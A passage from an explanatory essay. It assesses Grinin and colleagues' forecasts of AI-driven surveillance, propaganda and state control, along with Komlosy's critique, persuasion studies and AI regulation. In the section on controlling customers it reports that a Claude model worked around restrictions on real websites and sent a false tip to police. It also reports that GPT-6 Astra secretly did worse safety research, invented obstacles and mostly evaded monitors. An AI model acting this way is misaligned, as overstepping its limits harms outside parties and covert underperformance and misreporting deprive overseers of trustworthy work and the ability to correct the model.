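Here N is the population, x is material output per person, x₀ is the output per person needed to survive, and r is a constant. If x falls below x₀, the population shrinks. The growth rate peaks at a quarter of r when x is twice the survival level, and falls to 9 percent of r when x is ten times the survival level. The equation therefore reproduces the fall in birth rates as countries become richer, and the population levels off without famine.

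Living standards follow from a second equation:

x = S(1 − g₁ − g₂)/q

S is the level of technology, g₁ is the share of output that goes to investment (including the supply of resources), g₂ is the share that goes to the environment, and q is the rate at which people use things up. If the two shares are 20 and 10 percent, 70 percent of output is left for consumption. Population does not appear in the equation, so in this model population growth does not make everyone poorer.

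The model is useful for showing why growth might slow down gently. In *Modeling Social Self-Organization and Historical Dynamics*, Akaev, Malkov, Grinin and colleagues (2023) call this a shift from an "epoch of growth" to an "era of deceleration". But the team assumes that technology and spending will solve the resource and environmental problems, so the model cannot show whether they will. The team also concludes that stronger central control is inevitable, because somebody has to decide how much to spend on common problems. Many separate governments could also make those decisions, as they do now.

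The two equations also contain nothing about freedom, surveillance or who holds power. The team matches new feudalism to a version of the model with slow innovation and high environmental costs, but they chose those values themselves. They get closer to politics with a separate model by Malkov, in which competition for a fixed amount of resources ends in monopoly. The winner, which could be a state, a group of companies or an internet giant, then decides how to distribute the resources.

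That result depends on the claim that the period in which everyone can gain is over. This claim fits badly with the second equation, in which better technology keeps raising output per person unless resource and environmental costs rise fast enough to cancel the gain. If output per person is still growing, everyone can still gain, and Malkov's model gives no reason to expect a monopoly.

### Andrea Komlosy's use of the theory

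Andrea Komlosy, a historian at the University of Vienna, both uses and criticizes the theory. In *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?* (2025), her review of the three authors' 2024 book, she writes that there is hardly a more precise and comprehensive forecast of the move from industrial to cybernetic capitalism, but she does not think the move is inevitable. She finds traces of "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems, and wants more discussion of the limits of self-improving systems and of people who refuse them.

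Her main worry is political. If governments let data analysis determine their decisions, citizens will have less to decide, and she considers a shift to authoritarian or technocratic rule highly probable. The authors reject the idea of people merging with machines, but she asks whether the long, protected and monitored life they describe might also take away people's rights and freedom. This is a good objection because it applies even to the future the authors hope for. Constant monitoring that keeps people healthy can reduce their freedom even if the system works as intended and nobody misuses it.

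Komlosy had already used the theory in her own book, *Zeitenwende* ("Turn of an Era", 2022). In *Re-examining the Concept of Secular Transformation* (2024), she credits the Grinins and Korotayev with the model she builds on, which combines three cycles: the accumulation of capital, the rise and fall of leading powers, and the production principle. She warns that forecasts based on so few past revolutions may be vague or even speculative. She therefore treats the pandemic as a chance to observe the change as it happens.

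In her own contribution, she argues that people who use digital services are "givers", because companies turn records of their behaviour into new products. This gives capitalism a new source of profit, so she doubts that it is about to collapse or is turning into a new feudalism, a label she finds misleading. Digital identity is part of the same process. QR codes let some people through a door and keep others out, and once people are used to them, other services can adopt them.

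Komlosy agrees that the pandemic accelerated the Cybernetic Revolution, but her agreement is not independent support. The revised e-state paper cites an article that she and Hannes Hofbauer wrote in 2020, and she writes that Grinin and Korotayev took her observations into account.

Her medical claims are also unreliable. In the review she writes that governments, health organizations and the media "constructed a health crisis" out of a fairly curable disease, but the World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. In the 2024 article she claims that states must follow the organization's rules once it declares an emergency, but its emergency recommendations are not binding.

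The claim about public resistance is better supported. The claim is that the controls made surveillance more acceptable but also produced a mass movement against it, which might change the course or pace of the transformation. China's retreat from health codes after the protests of November 2022 is some evidence for this, although the economic cost of the restrictions and the spread of the virus also gave the government reasons to drop them.

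## Surveillance, manipulation and the control of AI, 2023–2026

During the pandemic, Grinin and his colleagues described an e-state in which automatic systems would check what people do. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Leonid and Anton Grinin began to worry that the owners of such systems could also influence what people think. They wrote about this with Igor Grinin of Volgograd State Technical University in two articles, published in Russian in 2023 and in English in 2024. Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) argue in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is only a tool and that the danger comes from the people who order and own it.

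### Profiling and propaganda

A political party that wants to win over a group of undecided voters can use a language model to analyse their posts and work out how they reason. It can then track changes in the group's size and opinions and adjust its message. Grinin and colleagues think this threatens privacy and free choice, especially because companies keep their algorithms closed.

Tailoring messages to individuals may matter less than they fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults talk to chatbots about political issues. Giving the chatbot information about the person made little difference to its persuasiveness. Extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent, but these methods also tended to make the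 chatbots less accurate. Profiles could still help a campaign choose whom to contact.

Grinin and colleagues worry even more about chatbots being used for propaganda. They expect people to grow lazy, stop checking answers and pick up the chatbot's way of thinking, into which its "sponsors and owners" can insert whatever they like. An owner could fill the training data with slanted texts, or censor a subject by making the chatbot avoid it. They also expect conflict between ideological chatbots, like that between websites now.

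Some of this has happened. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The effect of planting slanted texts is less clear. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of about 5 percent later that year, and thought chatbots repeated such claims mainly on subjects with few reliable sources.

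### How well AI persuades people

AI is very good at persuasion when it argues openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations, which are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers.

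Hidden persuasion by a chatbot changed opinions much less than open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

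The method that Grinin and colleagues describe, a hidden slant in everyday answers, had about a twentieth of the effect of an open argument, perhaps partly because people seldom talk to a chatbot about any particular policy. A slant that covered many subjects for years might do more, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close vote if it carried over to how people voted. Still, a government that wanted to change minds quickly would do better with chatbots that argue openly. Making algorithms transparent would not help much against such chatbots, because users already know what they are trying to do.

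The European Union's AI Act bans some social rating. It also bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A slightly slanted chatbot probably would not fall under this ban.

### Digital voting

Grinin and colleagues are also suspicious of digital voting. They cite *Democracy by Design* (2023), in which Dirk Helbing and colleagues discuss how digital tools could give citizens a larger part in decisions. Grinin and colleagues list "shaping people's views" among the paper's main directions, along with correcting false information, using collective intelligence and building voting systems. They suggest that new voting models could become a subtler way to influence decisions, and add that left-wing politicians already try to "brainwash" voters.

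This reading is unfair. Helbing and colleagues want digital tools to increase participation, make governments more accountable and represent more people, and they warn that the same tools could reinforce imbalances of power. Helbing had also warned for years against "big nudging", the use of personal data to steer people's behaviour.

The phrase about shaping views may come from a misunderstanding. In the Russian version, Grinin and colleagues wrote *formirovanie mneniya lyudei*, which can also mean "the formation of people's opinions", an ordinary research topic about how views spread through a group. Whoever designs a vote can favour a result through the choice of options or the counting rule, but that applies to paper ballots too.

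### Brain decoding

Grinin and colleagues want governments to stop one kind of research altogether. In their main example, a person listens to podcasts for up to 15 hours in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. A program learns which patterns of brain activity go with which words. It can then turn new patterns into text that roughly matches the meaning of what the person hears or imagines.

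They doubt that true mind-reading is possible but think even small successes would be extremely dangerous, because governments could start to punish "thought crime". They point out that people in many countries, including Russia, can already be prosecuted for what they say.

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built this decoder and found that it needed the person's cooperation. A decoder trained on one person did not work on another, and people could defeat it by silently counting or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training for a new person to about an hour, so these protections may not last. But a strict rule on consent would deal with most of the present danger and let scientists continue work that might help patients who cannot speak.

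Grinin and colleagues also misread *Thought Cloning*, a 2023 paper by Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, as a step towards reading people's minds. Hu and Clune trained a computer agent in a simple simulated world on actions paired with written thoughts, so that it would put its plans into words as it acted. One purpose was safety, since a person who can read the plan can stop the agent before it does something dangerous. A ban on this research would remove a possible way to control AI.

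### Controlling the customers

In *Будущие технологии XXI столетия* ("Future Technologies of the 21st Century"), Leonid and Anton Grinin (2022) were still writing about technological power in general. They wrote that society had to control this "faceless and anonymous" power, which could suppress freedom and initiative. They proposed forecasting harm and preparing political and legal mechanisms. In *Technologies*, their chapter from the same project, they also recommended ways to reach the most favourable future.

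The later articles blame people: "It is not the technology that should be controlled, but its customers". The Russian word for customers, *zakazchiki*, means those who commission something, such as ministries, intelligence services and large companies, rather than people who use a chatbot.

Grinin and colleagues argue that no non-human intelligence is an independent actor, and they believe none ever will be, so the aims of the people in charge decide what AI does. They therefore see the real danger as an unaccountable elite and think that fear of AI itself distracts from it. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that AI might soon eclipse humanity, they called this "technological hysteria".

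This premise fits awkwardly with their idea of self-regulating systems. In the first of the two articles, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) write that such systems can sometimes make complex decisions. They list goals, planning and self-development among AI's abilities, and note that algorithms already make final decisions in some trading, lending and border checks. According to Harper, in their 2024 book they expect systems that change their own functions as conditions change and eventually make decisions without human intervention.

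The two positions can be reconciled, because a system can work independently and still serve someone else's purpose. A bank that wants profitable loans, for example, may let an algorithm decide who gets them. The premise then holds as long as the system serves that purpose, and two recent reports give reasons to doubt that it always will.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case from July, which *Fortune* also covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet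 access for all its internal evaluations.

The second case is harder to reconcile with the premise. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when it presented the work as AI capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Staff had also seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

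A defender of Grinin could reply that neither model was an independent political actor. Anthropic could cut off Claude's access and did so. OpenAI had trained Astra, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards, so the company's own methods probably caused the fault. Calling the model an actor might even help the company avoid responsibility. Grinin and colleagues also accept that training a model to behave well has fundamental limits, and they compare the resulting incidents to industrial accidents, which safety rules keep rare.

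This is a good reply about who is responsible, but it does not show that the customers are in control. The owner of a broken machine can usually see that it is broken, but OpenAI often could not tell that it was not getting what it had asked for, because Astra's poor work could pass for an honest failure. Penalties would give the company a reason to look for such behaviour but not a way to find it. Somebody has to control both the technology and its customers. In practice Grinin and colleagues seem to agree, since most of their remedies are limits on the technology.

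### The charge against "globalists"

Grinin and colleagues most fear the customers they call "globalists", their name for a group of extremely powerful people. They accuse this group, together with politicians and financial tycoons, of wanting to take life's most important decisions away from individuals and impose its own goals on humanity.

As evidence of the ideology, they cite a 2016 *Financial Times* essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which they call apologetics. Harari describes a belief that algorithms should decide for people, which he calls Dataism, but he ends with advice for readers who want to stay beyond the algorithms' reach.

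They also cite a 100-million-dollar American intelligence programme that studied how the brain computes, as a sign that secretive agencies will be the first to benefit from AI. The programme's scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and published the data openly.

The rest of their evidence is financial. They argue that companies and analysts stirred up excitement about AI in 2023 to raise share prices. Tesla, for example, gained $80 billion in market value in one day after Morgan Stanley analysts linked it to AI.

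None of this is evidence of a common plan, and Grinin and colleagues do not name the group's members. Governments and investors have strong interests in AI, and a few companies have a great deal of power over it. That is a serious problem, but it can be explained without a hidden elite.

### Remedies and an unsolved dilemma

Grinin and colleagues want governments to limit the capabilities of AI early and loosen the limits later, because a technology that has grown without limits is much harder to restrict. According to Komlosy, the 2024 book also considers moratoria on research and rules on how many political decisions governments may hand over to automatic systems. This is a large change for Grinin, who in 2008 thought controlling the speed and direction of technology was utopian. Komlosy is sceptical and thinks regulation often speeds up a technology, which can happen when clear rules make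 investing in it safer.

Grinin and colleagues also want transparent algorithms. A company can publish its instructions and describe its data, but this may not explain what a model does. OpenAI had full access to Astra and still did not find the exact cause of its behaviour.

They also propose limits on training data. They argue that people created the texts, pictures and conversations that models learn from, but developers treat this material as if it belonged to no one. Governments and courts have partly addressed this. Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies to publish a summary of the training data for new general-purpose models. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

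The remaining proposals are to break up monopolies and to write safety rules like those for drugs and chemicals. Breaking up monopolies would reduce the power of the largest customers but leave regulators with more companies to watch. The comparison with drugs is limited because a regulator approves a drug for particular uses after trials, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed use. A model that underperforms undetected can also make a test misleading.

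All these remedies need someone to enforce them, and Grinin and colleagues regard governments as some of the main customers. They say that American agencies violate the AI principles the White House published in 2022, and they dismiss UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as a declaration that no one intends to follow. They ask, but do not answer, how a country can limit generative AI without turning it into a tool for strengthening government power.

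They give the example of China, which they say was preparing a law against any generative AI whose training data contained more than 5 percent "illegal and harmful" content. They take that phrase to mean whatever China's internet censorship blocks. The actual rule was narrower. A draft technical standard of October 2023 told companies to reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or harmful, and a national standard with a similar rule took effect in November 2025. The example still supports their point, because the standard covers threats to state power and to "core socialist values" as well as discrimination. A company that follows the safety rules therefore also has to enforce the censorship.

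Democracies have a milder form of the problem. Grinin and colleagues welcome the EU's AI Act, but it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of what they fear from intelligence services. They think a United Nations body would be useful but expect competition between states to limit it. This differs sharply from Grinin's 2008 argument that governments mostly give up powers voluntarily. A more practical answer is to divide the power to regulate, so that independent courts can overrule the regulator and outside researchers can examine both the regulator and the companies. That would not remove the dilemma, but it would make the rules harder to misuse.

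### The predictions against the record in late 2026

Grinin and colleagues had already published most of their predictions in the 2023 Russian version. They rejected forecasts that AI would replace 30 to 50 percent of jobs by 2030. They expected AI to begin as an assistant, as satellite navigation helped taxi drivers without replacing them. Later, they predicted, it would take over work from translators, proofreaders, illustrators and others, starting with the less skilled.

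Their caution about the total looks sensible so far. *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios report from November 2026, cites a finding by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. That is about 1 percent of American employment, and AI is only a possible cause. The gap came from less hiring, not from layoffs. If AI is the cause, it is already doing work that job seekers would have been hired for, even if it mostly assists people who have jobs.

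They wrongly expected AI to take decades to reduce the demand for programmers, and thought it would threaten translators sooner. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that *Business Standard* reported. The change has clearly begun, though employment may change more slowly because programmers do more than write code.

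They also underestimated chatbots as a business. In the first article they thought chatbots were unlikely to sell widely, since companies gave some of the services away. By the end of November 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about 50 billion dollars, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that *Fortune* summarized. They also seriously doubted Stargate, a 100-billion-dollar computing project that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing, and suspected that the news was meant to support share prices. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced a 500-billion-dollar project under the same name in January 2025, and its first site was running later that year.

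They expected AI to develop considerably faster but called a tenfold acceleration an exaggeration. This is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI development. They also held that general AI, which could do most of the tasks a person can, was "still far away". That view is easier to compare with events, and it looks doubtful.

In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

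It is too early to judge their economic forecast. They thought it would be optimistic to expect generative AI to add 1 percent to world output within ten years, by about 2033. In the 2022 article, Grinin and Grinin had considered an alternative scenario in which AI remained the leading technology, but they thought its supporters underestimated medicine and biotechnology. So far events have followed that alternative, though their main scenario, a breakthrough in medicine, does not begin until the 2030s.
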